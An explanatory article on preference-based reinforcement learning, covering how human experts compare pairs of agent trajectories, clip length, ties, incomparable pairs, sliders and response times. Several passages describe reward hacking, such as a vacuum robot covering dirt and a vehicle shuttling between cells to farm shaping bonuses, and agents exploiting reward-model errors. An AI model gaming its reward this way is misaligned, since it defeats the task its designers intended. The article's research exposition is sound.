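# How experts compare pairs of trajectories to train reinforcement learning agents

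## What is the expert asked to do, and why compare?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from comparisons. A person looks at two examples of the agent's behaviour and says which is better, and an algorithm uses many such answers to improve the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody has to write a rule in advance that gives the agent a numerical reward for what it does, and the comparisons replace that rule.

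*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits two research groups with independently introducing the method in 2011. The survey classes it as one branch of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which also includes learning from corrections, advice and remarks in plain language. The comparison method is older than RLHF's best-known use, training large language models, and roboticists still work on it. For example, *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to train simulated robots to handle objects and move around.

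### A delivery vehicle on a grid

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, collected people's preferences about a delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination on a grid of streets. The vehicle moves one cell at a time in any of four directions. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which reuses the grid, a move into a house or off the edge leaves the vehicle in place. In the simplest version of the task, each move subtracts 1 point and reaching the destination adds 50.

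The vehicle is the agent, which makes the decisions. Its state is its situation at a given moment, here the cell it occupies, and its actions are the four moves. A policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The rule can be fixed ("at this corner, go north") or give probabilities ("north nine times in ten, otherwise east"). The reward is the number attached to each step.

One run of the vehicle produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions it passes through:

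$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n)$$

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. A direct run of six moves has a return of 50 − 6 = 44. A run that takes ten moves because of a detour has a return of 40, and one that circles for ten moves without arriving has a return of −10. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected, or average, return, since the policy or the surroundings may involve chance. Many formulations also multiply each later reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 so that early rewards count for more, but the delivery task doesn't use one.

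A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, such as three moves from the middle of a run. Its partial return is the sum of the rewards within it, which is −3 for three ordinary moves.

### The same problem without its reward

Now take the points away. The streets, the moves and the destination remain, but the algorithm has no sign that arriving is good or that wandering is bad. Researchers call what is left a Markov decision process without reward. (A Markov decision process is a task in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action.)

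*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) replaces the reward with the probability ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) that the expert prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. The preference is expressed as a probability because the expert can make mistakes. The algorithm never observes ρ, only a list of the expert's answers.

What should a policy do with such a list? In the survey's most general statement, a policy satisfies the answer "τ₁ is better than τ₂" if it is more likely to produce τ₁ than τ₂. The probability that policy π produces a trajectory is

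$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\delta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where μ gives the chance of starting in s₀ and δ the chance that an action leads to a given next state. Training can change only π. Taken literally this is a weak demand: a policy that took the six-move route on 51% of runs and the ten-move route on 49% would meet it. So the aim becomes to make the difference between the two probabilities as large as possible. With many answers, widening one gap may narrow another, and the general objective is therefore a weighted sum over all of them. Wirth and colleagues point out that one might want to give more weight to answers about dangerous behaviour, but every method they surveyed weights all answers equally.

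The way a run ends can reveal part of the task even when the agent sees no reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who scaled the method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, noticed that many simulators end a run when the robot falls over. They removed such endings so that the agent had to learn from the expert's answers that falling is bad. A delivery run that stops on arrival would give a similar hint.

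### The loop, and who the expert is

Training usually starts with a set of trajectories from earlier recordings or from an initial policy, which is often random. The expert receives a pair of trajectories, called a query, and answers it. The algorithm computes a new policy from the answers so far, the new policy produces new trajectories, and the expert compares some of those. Wirth and colleagues describe this cycle as the typical form, though some methods go through it only once, using previously collected data. An algorithm can use the answers to learn a reward model (an estimate of the expert's reward function), a policy directly, or a predictor of which option the expert would prefer.

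One pass may be too few. Early in the delivery example, both vehicles in a pair wander, and the expert picks the one that ended nearer the destination. That choice gives no information about the difference between a six-move and a ten-move delivery, because no vehicle has delivered anything yet. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

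The "expert" may need little expertise. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes someone who knows enough to judge and rank behaviours but may be unable to produce them. Christiano and colleagues asked for even less. Their contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. This took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment. For some behaviours the researchers answered the queries themselves, and in other experiments a program replaced the expert and always chose the option with the higher hidden reward. Such a program is a convenient way to check an algorithm, but it doesn't reproduce the inconsistency of human judgements.

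Comparing whole trajectories also makes the expert's job easier. To say whether north or east is the better move at a junction, the expert has to foresee where each leads. The expert can see the outcomes of two finished runs, which is why Wirth and colleagues consider this arguably the least demanding kind of preference. But if the expert prefers the six-move run to the ten-move run, the algorithm has to find the wrong turn by other means, because the expert's preference doesn't identify it. This is called the credit assignment problem.

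### Why not write the reward by hand?

For the delivery vehicle, one could: the rule fits in a sentence. Wirth and colleagues give four reasons why other tasks are harder.

One is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the task. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, so it may cover the dirt up.

Shaping causes another problem. A reward that comes only at the end gives an untrained agent little to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, and these can distort the goal. Suppose the delivery vehicle got 3 extra points for each move towards the destination. Stepping forward would then earn 2 points and stepping back would lose 1, so a vehicle that shuttled between two cells would gain 1 point per cycle. After 63 cycles it would have 63 points, more than the 62 it would earn by driving straight there.

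Some outcomes also seem to call for an infinite penalty. Standard algorithms cannot work with one, because if every policy carries some risk of such an outcome, every expected return is minus infinity and no policy is better than any other. The designer has to choose a finite penalty instead, which determines how much risk the agent will accept in exchange for other gains. If each move carries a penalty of one point, a penalty of 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian would make saving one move worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues cite a study of medical treatment that assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death.

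The last difficulty is balancing several goals, such as speed and comfort, when nobody can say in advance how much of one to give up for another. Designers then try one set of weights for the goals after another and look at what the agent does.

In practice, people seem to write most rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors explained how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had used this method. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched expert practitioners at work and found that they typically made the mistake of judging how good each action was in each state on its own, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the run. The shuttling vehicle on the grid is an example of this mistake, because a bonus for moving closer is sensible for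 any single move but not when added up over the run.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measured how much work it takes to set a reward's weights by hand. They asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set the eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone saw pairs of clips with a domain expert's preferences, and the return that their current weights gave to each clip. Five participants saw nothing else. They adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert's preferences. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. With so few participants, both percentages are rough (the standard errors are 20 and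 18 points). Still, the results suggest that setting the weights is hard even for specialists who are working on a standard test problem and can see the expert's preferences.

Language models can now write reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones, but two of its authors also watched what the trained agents did. On a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. So the benchmark's reward was at least partly at fault, and writing better training rewards would not have fixed that.

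Reward hacking can still happen when agents are trained from comparisons. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent trained on a reward model often learns to exploit the places where the model is wrong. But comparisons let people reject the resulting behaviour when they see it, without first working out which term of a formula caused it.

### Why not show the agent what to do?

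Another way to avoid writing a reward is to demonstrate the task. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains an agent on it. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that more than one reward function usually fits the same demonstrations, that the agent struggles to do better than the expert, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, someone who drives aggressively may prefer a robot taxi that drives cautiously.

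Comparisons can also teach behaviours that nobody can demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. Most people can tell which of two backflips is better, even though controlling the robot by hand would be very hard.

The original motivating case was swarm robots, where the designer programs each small, simple machine but cares about what the group achieves. The expert cannot easily write a reward, because the goal belongs to the swarm and nobody knows what one robot's left turn contributes to it. The expert cannot demonstrate the task either. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) points out that an expert can hardly impersonate a swarm robot and usually does not know what the individual robot ought to be doing. It compares the problem to designing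 an ant so that the colony completes a task. The paper proposed that the expert just rank the behaviours the robots produce, since the expert can still watch two attempts and say which went better.

This is a good argument for comparisons, but the experiments behind it were small, with one robot finding its way through a maze and two robots that had to synchronise their behaviour. Later work has also weakened it somewhat. In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) let the user demonstrate the result instead of the behaviour, by marking where 20 robots should end up. In simulations of four missions, five such arrangements per mission were enough for this method to match two design methods that were given the true objective, although it was allowed fifty times as much computation. It works only for missions that a final arrangement can describe, which excludes synchronising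 the behaviour of two robots.

### Why not ask for a score?

The main argument for asking the expert to compare two runs, rather than score each out of ten, is that it is hard to score consistently. Early in training, an expert might give a 9 to a delivery vehicle that arrives at all. Three hundred runs later, the same performance might get a 4, so the algorithm receives two different scores for the same behaviour. If the expert is asked which of two runs is better, the answer is the same at both times. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to score consistently.

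Fürnkranz and colleagues add that numerical rewards are often arbitrary. In football, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is unclear by how much. They argue that choosing the best action requires only the order. That is true when each action has a certain outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the differences also matter, because the order alone cannot determine whether a sure corner is better than a gamble between a goal and a throw-in. Their framework therefore leaves some pairs of policies unranked.

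Each comparison provides little information. An expert who prefers the 44-point delivery to the 40-point one would give the same answer if the alternative were the vehicle that circled and finished on −10. To recover how much better one trajectory is than another, an algorithm has to combine many answers with an assumption about how people choose. This is most often the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores. A mark out of ten would convey that difference directly if the expert used the scale consistently. Wirth and colleagues thought it unclear whether people can provide this extra information reliably, and the choice between scores and comparisons depends largely on whether they can.

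## What does the expert see, and which answers can they give?

Each comparison gives the algorithm little information, so it matters what the expert compares. The expert can be shown two actions in one state, two states, two segments or two whole trajectories. Comparing actions or states requires the expert to predict what would follow, whereas comparing segments or trajectories requires the algorithm to work out which part of the behaviour led to the expert's answer.

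### Actions, states, segments and whole runs

An action preference compares two actions in the same state, as in "at this corner, north is better than east". If the expert judges the actions by their long-term results, the algorithm only has to choose the preferred action in each state and generalise to states the expert never judged. But the expert then has to foresee what follows each action. To make this easier, Wirth and colleagues describe having the algorithm follow a known policy after each of the two actions and showing the expert sample runs. Answers about short-term results ("the street to the north is smoother") are hard to use, because each one applies to a single state and the algorithm can't tell from it how to weigh a good step here against a bad step elsewhere.

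In a state preference, the expert judges that the vehicle is better off in one cell than in another. Formally, some action in the better cell is preferred to every action in the worse one. With state preferences, the expert can compare distant parts of the grid, which action preferences don't allow, but the algorithm can only steer towards the good cells if it also has information about which action leads to which cell. The expert still has to forecast, because a cell two blocks from the destination may be worse than one four blocks away if a row of houses separates the nearer cell from the destination.

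An expert who compares whole trajectories only has to judge what happened, and Wirth and colleagues report that most methods use this kind of preference. It is also the most general kind, since an action preference is a comparison of two trajectories one step long. The drawback is the credit assignment problem, because the preference doesn't identify which states or actions made one trajectory better.

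Showing the expert a short segment instead of a whole run gives the algorithm fewer moves to consider, but the expert can't see how the run ends. In a three-move clip, a vehicle that drives away from its destination may be lost or taking an indirect route, and the expert has to guess which.

### Pairs that start in different places

Suppose one vehicle starts two cells from the destination and arrives, so its partial return is 50 − 2 = 48. Another starts twelve cells away and drives three moves in the right direction, so its partial return is −3. Neither vehicle makes a mistake. An expert who picks the one that arrived may prefer it for its driving or for its starting position, and the algorithm cannot distinguish these reasons.

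Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle trajectories from different initial states. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on clips that mostly started in different states. They did not assume that they could reset the simulator to any state. They acknowledged that different starting states make answers harder to interpret, and they dealt with this partly through instructions. They told the people who judged Atari games to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so that an agent got no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. If a clip began after the agent had died, the judges could treat it as average play.

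People may find it hard to ignore a clip's starting point. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) cut clips of 20 time steps from expert runs of a robot arm opening a window. Asked which clip did more for the task, labellers clearly favoured clips from later in the run. All the clips came from competent runs, so these answers mostly reflected how far along the robot was. The question made this likely, since pulling the handle does more to open a window than moving towards it. Such answers don't show which of two ways of gripping the handle is better. Luan and colleagues also analysed the worst case, in which the stage alone decides every comparison between clips from different stages. Mixing stages then requires extra queries, whose number grows with the square of the number of stages.

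The obvious remedy is to start both clips from the same state. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which uses comparisons to evaluate robot policies, pairs videos that share initial conditions and task instructions. On the delivery grid, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used pairs with a common start in some experiments and different starts in another. A common start is easy to arrange in a simulator that can be reset at will, but with a physical robot, somebody has to put everything back.

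### A labelling session

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips on a web page, each clip one to two seconds long. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for "tie" and the down key for "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds, so the 700 answers for a simulated robot took between 35 minutes and an hour.

The general instruction was to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what the clip showed, followed by a short description of the task. For a one-legged hopping robot, the main criterion was movement to the right, and the height of the robot's centre decided between clips in which it moved about equally well to the right. For an arm that reaches for a dot, staying at a medium distance throughout was better than being close for part of the clip and far away for the rest. The Atari contractors also had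 to play the game for five minutes, since short clips make little sense to someone who has never played.

These descriptions partly serve as a reward function. The researchers wrote the rule "movement first, then height," and the contractors applied it by eye. That is reasonable in an experiment on whether an algorithm can recover a known goal. But it means that the contractors were mostly not reporting their own preferences, and that the researchers had already settled some of the conflicts between criteria that make real comparisons hard.

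### How long should a clip be?

Christiano and colleagues compared single frames with clips on the simulated robots. With the same number of answers, the agents trained on single frames did much worse, and they would have needed many more comparisons to catch up. A comparison of single steps contains less information about what the task rewards. Human confusion over still pictures can't explain the result, because a program gave the answers in this test.

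The researchers found that with human judges, longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People needed some time to understand even the shortest clips, so adding frames to a short clip barely increased judging time. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, while each extra frame helped less than the ones before it. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clip length at which this proportional growth had begun, which was about 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games.

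The clips may have been too short for some tasks. An agent trained on human answers to play the Atari game Qbert never learned to beat the first level, and the researchers suspected that the short clips were confusing. On the whole, though, short clips made good use of people's time. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, who had earlier asked about whole trajectories, with less than ten times as much human time. The tasks and algorithms also differed, so this comparison only roughly indicates how much the short clips helped.

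*SP3O* (2026) derives a similar trade-off mathematically. If the expert can view N time steps in total and each segment has L steps, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{N}{2L}$$

With a budget of 600 moves on the delivery grid, the expert can compare 100 pairs of three-move segments or 10 pairs of thirty-move segments. When segments are very short, the expert has to estimate how good the situation is when each segment ends, and collecting more pairs doesn't remove the error in that estimate. With longer segments this error matters less, but there are fewer pairs, so the results are noisier. The best length is in between. The formula counts only the steps viewed, but people also need time to orient themselves in each new clip, so the best length for a human expert is probably greater than the formula suggests.

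### What people notice, and what they miss

For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm that picks up a can and puts it in a bin. All of them put either safety or efficiency first. Many had trouble settling on criteria because they didn't yet know what the robot could do. One participant thought knocking a can over was a serious failure, until a later video showed the robot pushing a can down and then picking it up. Another missed a small collision between the can and the table. Several were bored, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

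Lyu and colleagues then built an interface to help with these problems. Buttons replay the important moments, such as a collision or the release of the can. A chart compares a trajectory's most unusual feature, such as its path length, with the whole collection. The system begins with clearly different trajectories, so people see the range of behaviour early. After roughly every ten pairs, it repeats an earlier one, then praises the person if the answer is consistent or suggests a break if it isn't.

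In a test of the new interface, 42 people each compared 105 pairs of trajectories, plus 10 repeats. Half of the people used the new interface, and half used a plain one with two videos side by side.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs with the same answer | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own answers (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
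| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The interface made people more consistent and less bored, but they spent almost 40% longer on the work. These differences were statistically significant, while those in mental demand and confidence were not.

It is less clear that the answers got better. Consistency only means that people agreed with their own earlier answers, and a chart that highlights the same feature each time could make them consistent by steering them to that feature. The order of the pairs may also have raised consistency, since early pairs had more chances to be repeated and the system put the easier contrasts early. The study tested all the changes together, so the charts, the messages and the extra time could each explain some of the gain. Both groups were equally unsure whether they had overlooked important details.

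The display can also change which behaviour people prefer. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) had 31 people judge pairs of robot routes past a standing person. Each participant saw the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the standing person's viewpoint. Their choices on any two displays agreed only 67% to 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. When a participant's choices differed between virtual reality and a flat screen, the route picked on the flat screen tended to be shorter and straighter, and it sometimes passed closer to the standing person.

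The study doesn't show how much of the disagreement between displays was due to the displays themselves, because nobody judged a pair twice on the same one. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people with the plain interface changed 21% of their answers although nothing on the screen had changed. The tasks are different, but ordinary inconsistency could well account for a good part of the disagreement. De Heuvel and colleagues' advice to keep to one display while collecting answers seems sensible either way.

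*CRED* (2026) drew each robot's trajectory as arrows on a picture of the scene instead of showing a video. An expert can see the route at a glance but can't easily judge from a still picture how jerkily the robot moved.

Eye tracking gives some idea of how people inspect a pair, though the recent studies used images and animations rather than robot clips. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 30 people over 1,800 choices between images. About a second before deciding, people shifted their gaze towards the image they would choose, and they switched between images more often when they were unsure. A program that used only gaze predicted the choice 68% of the time. In *Reading Decisions from Gaze Direction during Graphics Turing Test of Gait Animation*, Knopp, Auras and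 colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of videos of a walking figure, one based on a recorded person and one on a computer model of the movement, and asked which was which. Eye movements reflected what the viewers decided but not which answer was correct. If the same holds for robot clips, gaze could help researchers spot hesitant answers but not confident mistakes.

### Better, equal or incomparable

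Preference theory distinguishes four possible answers. The records in this table come from Christiano and colleagues, who store each answer as a pair of numbers that split the preference between the two clips.

| Answer | Meaning | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly better | The first clip is better | (1, 0) |
| Equal | The clips are equally good | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Weakly better | The first clip is at least as good | None: the interface had no such button |
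| Incomparable | The expert cannot rank the clips | None: the algorithm discards the pair |

"Weakly better" means that the first clip is either better than the second or equally good, not that it is slightly better. To say how much better one clip is, the expert needs something like a slider.

Experts often answer "equal" when the clips are similar. *DAPPER* (2025) found that people judged around 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but when they did state a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity. *CLARIFY* (2025) likewise found that people struggled to tell apart segments with nearly the same return. So "equal" often means only that the expert cannot see a difference. Small differences can also add up. An expert who notices only gaps of more than 3 points would call deliveries worth 44 and 42 equal, and 42 and 40 equal, but would prefer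 44 to 40.

An algorithm can discard ties or learn from them. A tie, recorded as (0.5, 0.5), pushes the reward model to give both clips about the same score. Christiano and colleagues thought that ties were quite informative as long as they were not too common. In *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) added a rule that pulls the scores of tied clips together, and tested it with four existing algorithms on ten simulated tasks. The average improvement on eight of the tasks was 27%. On a task that allowed 400 queries, fewer than 5% of the answers (fewer than 20) stated a preference. The gain on that task was very large because the original algorithms had hardly learned anything.

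Ties mattered much less in *RENEW* (2026), which used comparisons to train world models, models that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Including ties made only a small difference, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. I think the two studies together suggest that ties matter mainly when there is little else to learn from. In both, a program gave the answers and called a tie by a fixed rule, so neither shows how well learning from ties works with people, who say "equal" for other reasons too.

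### When there is no single ranking

Suppose some streets on the grid are cobbled and jolt the parcels. One vehicle takes a cobbled route with 6 moves and 4 jolts, and another takes a paved route with 10 moves and no jolts. The expert cares about both speed and smoothness and cannot say which delivery is better. A third vehicle takes the cobbled route but wastes a move against the edge of the grid, for 7 moves and 4 jolts. The expert cannot rank this delivery against the paved one either, but it is plainly worse than the 6-move delivery.

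No single score fits these judgements if "cannot rank" means "equal". The 6-move and 7-move deliveries would both have to score the same as the paved one, and therefore the same as each other, which contradicts the one thing the expert is sure of. Slightly improving one option also helps to tell "equal" from "cannot rank". The improvement should make that option the better one if the two were exactly equal, but it need not settle the comparison if they were incomparable.

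Wirth and colleagues describe one line of work that makes this mistake, treating both indifference and incomparability as a 50% chance of each preference. Discarding the pair, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids the contradiction but can leave the reward model without information about how to weigh speed against smoothness. Suppose the model subtracts a points per move and b points per jolt. For any positive a and b, 6 moves score higher than 7 if the number of jolts is the same. But the paved route scores higher than the cobbled one only if b is larger than a. If the algorithm discards every pair in which speed and smoothness conflict, the remaining answers can't show which number is larger. The trained vehicle will still take one of the routes, but which one will depend on chance details of training.

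Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose to keep answers in which the expert does not rank the pair, and to learn from them. They point out that an expert may fail to rank a pair because the question is unclear or the information is incomplete, or because they understand both options and see a conflict between goals. Judges in Christiano and colleagues' sessions could press "can't tell" when they did not understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate, so that answer could cover both cases.

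Their model gives each trajectory a separate score for each goal. If speed is measured in moves and smoothness in jolts, the 6-move delivery beats the paved one by 4 on speed and loses by 4 on smoothness. The rating for "first is better" is half the sum of these differences, which is zero here. The rating for "incomparable" depends on the gap between the differences, which is large enough here to make it the most likely answer. If the differences were +4 and +4, the gap would be zero and "first is better" would be the most likely answer.

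This has drawbacks. The designer has to know how many goals there are. Drago and colleagues also prove that with two or more goals, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases keeps the fitting problem convex, so a solution that no small change can improve might not be the best overall. Finally, the result is a set of policies rather than a single best one. None of them beats another on every goal, so somebody has to choose one before the vehicle can leave.

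### Forcing a choice

Many studies allow neither "equal" nor "incomparable" as an answer. Taranovic and colleagues had ten people compare side-by-side videos of a simulated robot arm, 50 pairs per person on each of two tasks, with no tie option. De Heuvel and colleagues also required a choice. Other studies discourage ties. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could press the space bar for "equal" but were told to avoid it, and the screen showed each clip's true return to help with doubtful pairs. Most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return in such pairs, because a segment that scores well can look clumsy. They were evidently not just choosing the higher return. But a volunteer with no preference may well rely on the returns, and the answer then comes from the reward function that the method was supposed to do without.

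If experts can't answer that two trajectories are tied, they have to pick one even when they have no preference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which deals with pairs of language-model responses, assumes that people then choose at random. If so, the harm is limited. Each answer looks like a firm preference, but over many similar pairs the choices cancel out, and the algorithm needs extra queries to make up for the lack of a tie option.

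Incomparable pairs are worse, because an expert may decide them on different grounds each time. Suppose the expert is forced to choose. One day they think of the parcels and pick the paved route over the 6-move cobbled one. The next day they think of time and pick the 7-move cobbled route over the paved one. Since they also prefer the 6-move cobbled route to the 7-move one, their preferences form a cycle, and no score can fit all three. The algorithm will treat the inconsistency as error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues more generally that a forced choice can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that a single number cannot represent preferences that rest on several values with no common scale.

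There is nevertheless a case for forcing the expert to choose. The vehicle has to take one of the two routes, and an expert who is reluctant to choose may still have a stable view of how many moves are as bad as one jolt. A forced answer reveals that view, whereas a "can't tell" button would let the expert avoid giving it. Repeating some of the pairs would help show whether the expert has a stable view, because one who does should mostly give the same answer again.

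## How can the expert say more than which of two is better?

Most experts know more than a choice between two runs can convey. They can often say how much better a run was, how it compares with others they have watched, or why they chose it. To use this information, an algorithm must include it in the training loss, the number that training is designed to minimize.

For an ordinary choice, the reward model gives each trajectory a score R, the sum of its estimated rewards. The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

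$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

The loss for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred run scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Training therefore raises the preferred run's score relative to the other's. Most methods that use richer answers add a term to this loss or replace part of it.

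### How much better?

The smallest change is to add buttons for "slightly better" and "much better". If the label (1, 0) records a choice and (0.5, 0.5) a tie, then (0.75, 0.25) can record a slight preference. The loss is then smallest when the model gives the preferred run a 75% chance, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 between the scores. A graded label gives the gap a target size, whereas with (1, 0) a larger gap always lowers the loss. But somebody has to decide that "slightly" means 75%, and two experts may use the word differently.

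Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the buttons with a slider that runs from −1 (strong preference for one trajectory) to 1 (strong preference for the other). They assume that its position ψ is proportional to the difference in reward:

$$\psi = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{\beta}$$

Here β is the smallest difference in reward at which a given person pushes the slider all the way. It varies from person to person, so the algorithm estimates it along with the reward. An expert with a β of 54 would move the slider by 0.07 when comparing the 44-point and 40-point deliveries, and by 0.93 when comparing the 40-point delivery with the run that circled and finished on −10.

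Suppose the reward model for the cobbled streets subtracts *a* points per move and *b* per jolt. If the expert prefers the paved route (10 moves, no jolts) to the cobbled one (6 moves, 4 jolts), *b* must be larger than *a*. If the expert also prefers a smooth 6-move run to a smooth 10-move run, *a* must be positive. These choices alone allow a jolt to be as bad as 1.1 moves or as 100. But if the expert set the slider to 0.2 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, the first gap in reward (4*b* − 4*a*) is half the second (4*a*), so a jolt is exactly as bad as 1.5 moves.

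People don't position a slider exactly, so Wilde and colleagues keep a probability for every possible set of weights instead of solving for the weights. They update these probabilities after each answer, allowing for random error in the slider's position. In their simulations the error had a standard deviation of 0.1, but after pilot trials with people they assumed 0.35. With an error that large, a person who means 0.2 would put the slider on the wrong side about a quarter of the time.

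Two studies tested the slider, one with 18 people and the other with 14. Participants watched videos of a robot bringing a drink and answered ten queries with each method, either on the slider or by choosing "A", "B" or "about equal". The slider answers more accurately predicted how the same people would answer ten further slider queries. But participants' ratings of the best trajectory according to each learned reward did not differ significantly between the two methods. With only 120 trajectories to choose from, both methods may have found one that people liked. Participants also found the slider harder to use and no more expressive.

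### Which choice was easier?

An expert who can't put a number on a preference may still know which of two choices was easier. If choosing between the 44-point run and the −10 run was easier than choosing between the 44-point run and the 40-point run, the first gap is probably larger. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings of comparisons determine the whole reward function except for its zero point and unit.

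The question must be worded so that the expert says which decision was easier, not which pair looks more different. A cobbled route and a paved one are easy to tell apart on a screen, but choosing between them may be very hard. The expert also has to remember up to four trajectories, which is hard for people who already struggle with two.

People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times can indicate the strength of a preference without extra work from the expert. But some people are slower than others, and some clips take longer to understand. ResponseRank therefore compares response times only within a group of similar answers, such as those from one person, and uses only the order of those times.

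Suppose an expert answers one query in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. Let g₁ be the model's score gap for the quick answer and g₂ its gap for the slow one, both measured in favour of the run that the expert chose. The algorithm ranks the quick answer first, the slow answer second and a fixed score of zero last. It then computes the probability of this order by picking the items one at a time:

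$$P = \frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1} + e^{g_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2} + 1}$$

With gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, the probability is 42%. If the model swaps them, it falls to 17%, so training pushes the model to give the quicker answer the larger gap. The zero at the end penalises a model that scores the wrong run higher, which makes the gap negative. With only one answer in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so an algorithm can mix answers with and without response times.

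On artificial data, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so it came from the times. But a program generated those times, using formulas in which stronger preferences lead to faster answers. The experiments show that the algorithm can use this relationship if it exists, even when each simulated person works at a different speed. The relationship may be weaker with robot videos, because response times also include the time people spend watching. An expert who has to wait for a collision at the end of a clip will answer late even if their preference is strong.

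### Ranking more than two runs

Suppose the expert watches five deliveries, A to E, and ranks them from best to worst. The ranking implies an answer for every pair. A beats four runs, B beats three, C beats two and D beats one:

$$4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = \frac{5 \times 4}{2} = 10$$

An algorithm could store a ranking of five trajectories as ten preference labels, but the labels are not independent. Once the expert has put A above B and B above C, the label "A over C" follows and provides no new evidence. Ten separate answers could come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, many of them inconsistent, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, whereas a ranking has only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Seven well-chosen comparisons are always enough to sort five items.

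The errors are not independent either. If the expert overlooks that run A hit a kerb and ranks it first instead of last, all four labels that involve A are wrong. An algorithm that adds up ten Bradley–Terry losses counts this oversight four times and becomes too confident.

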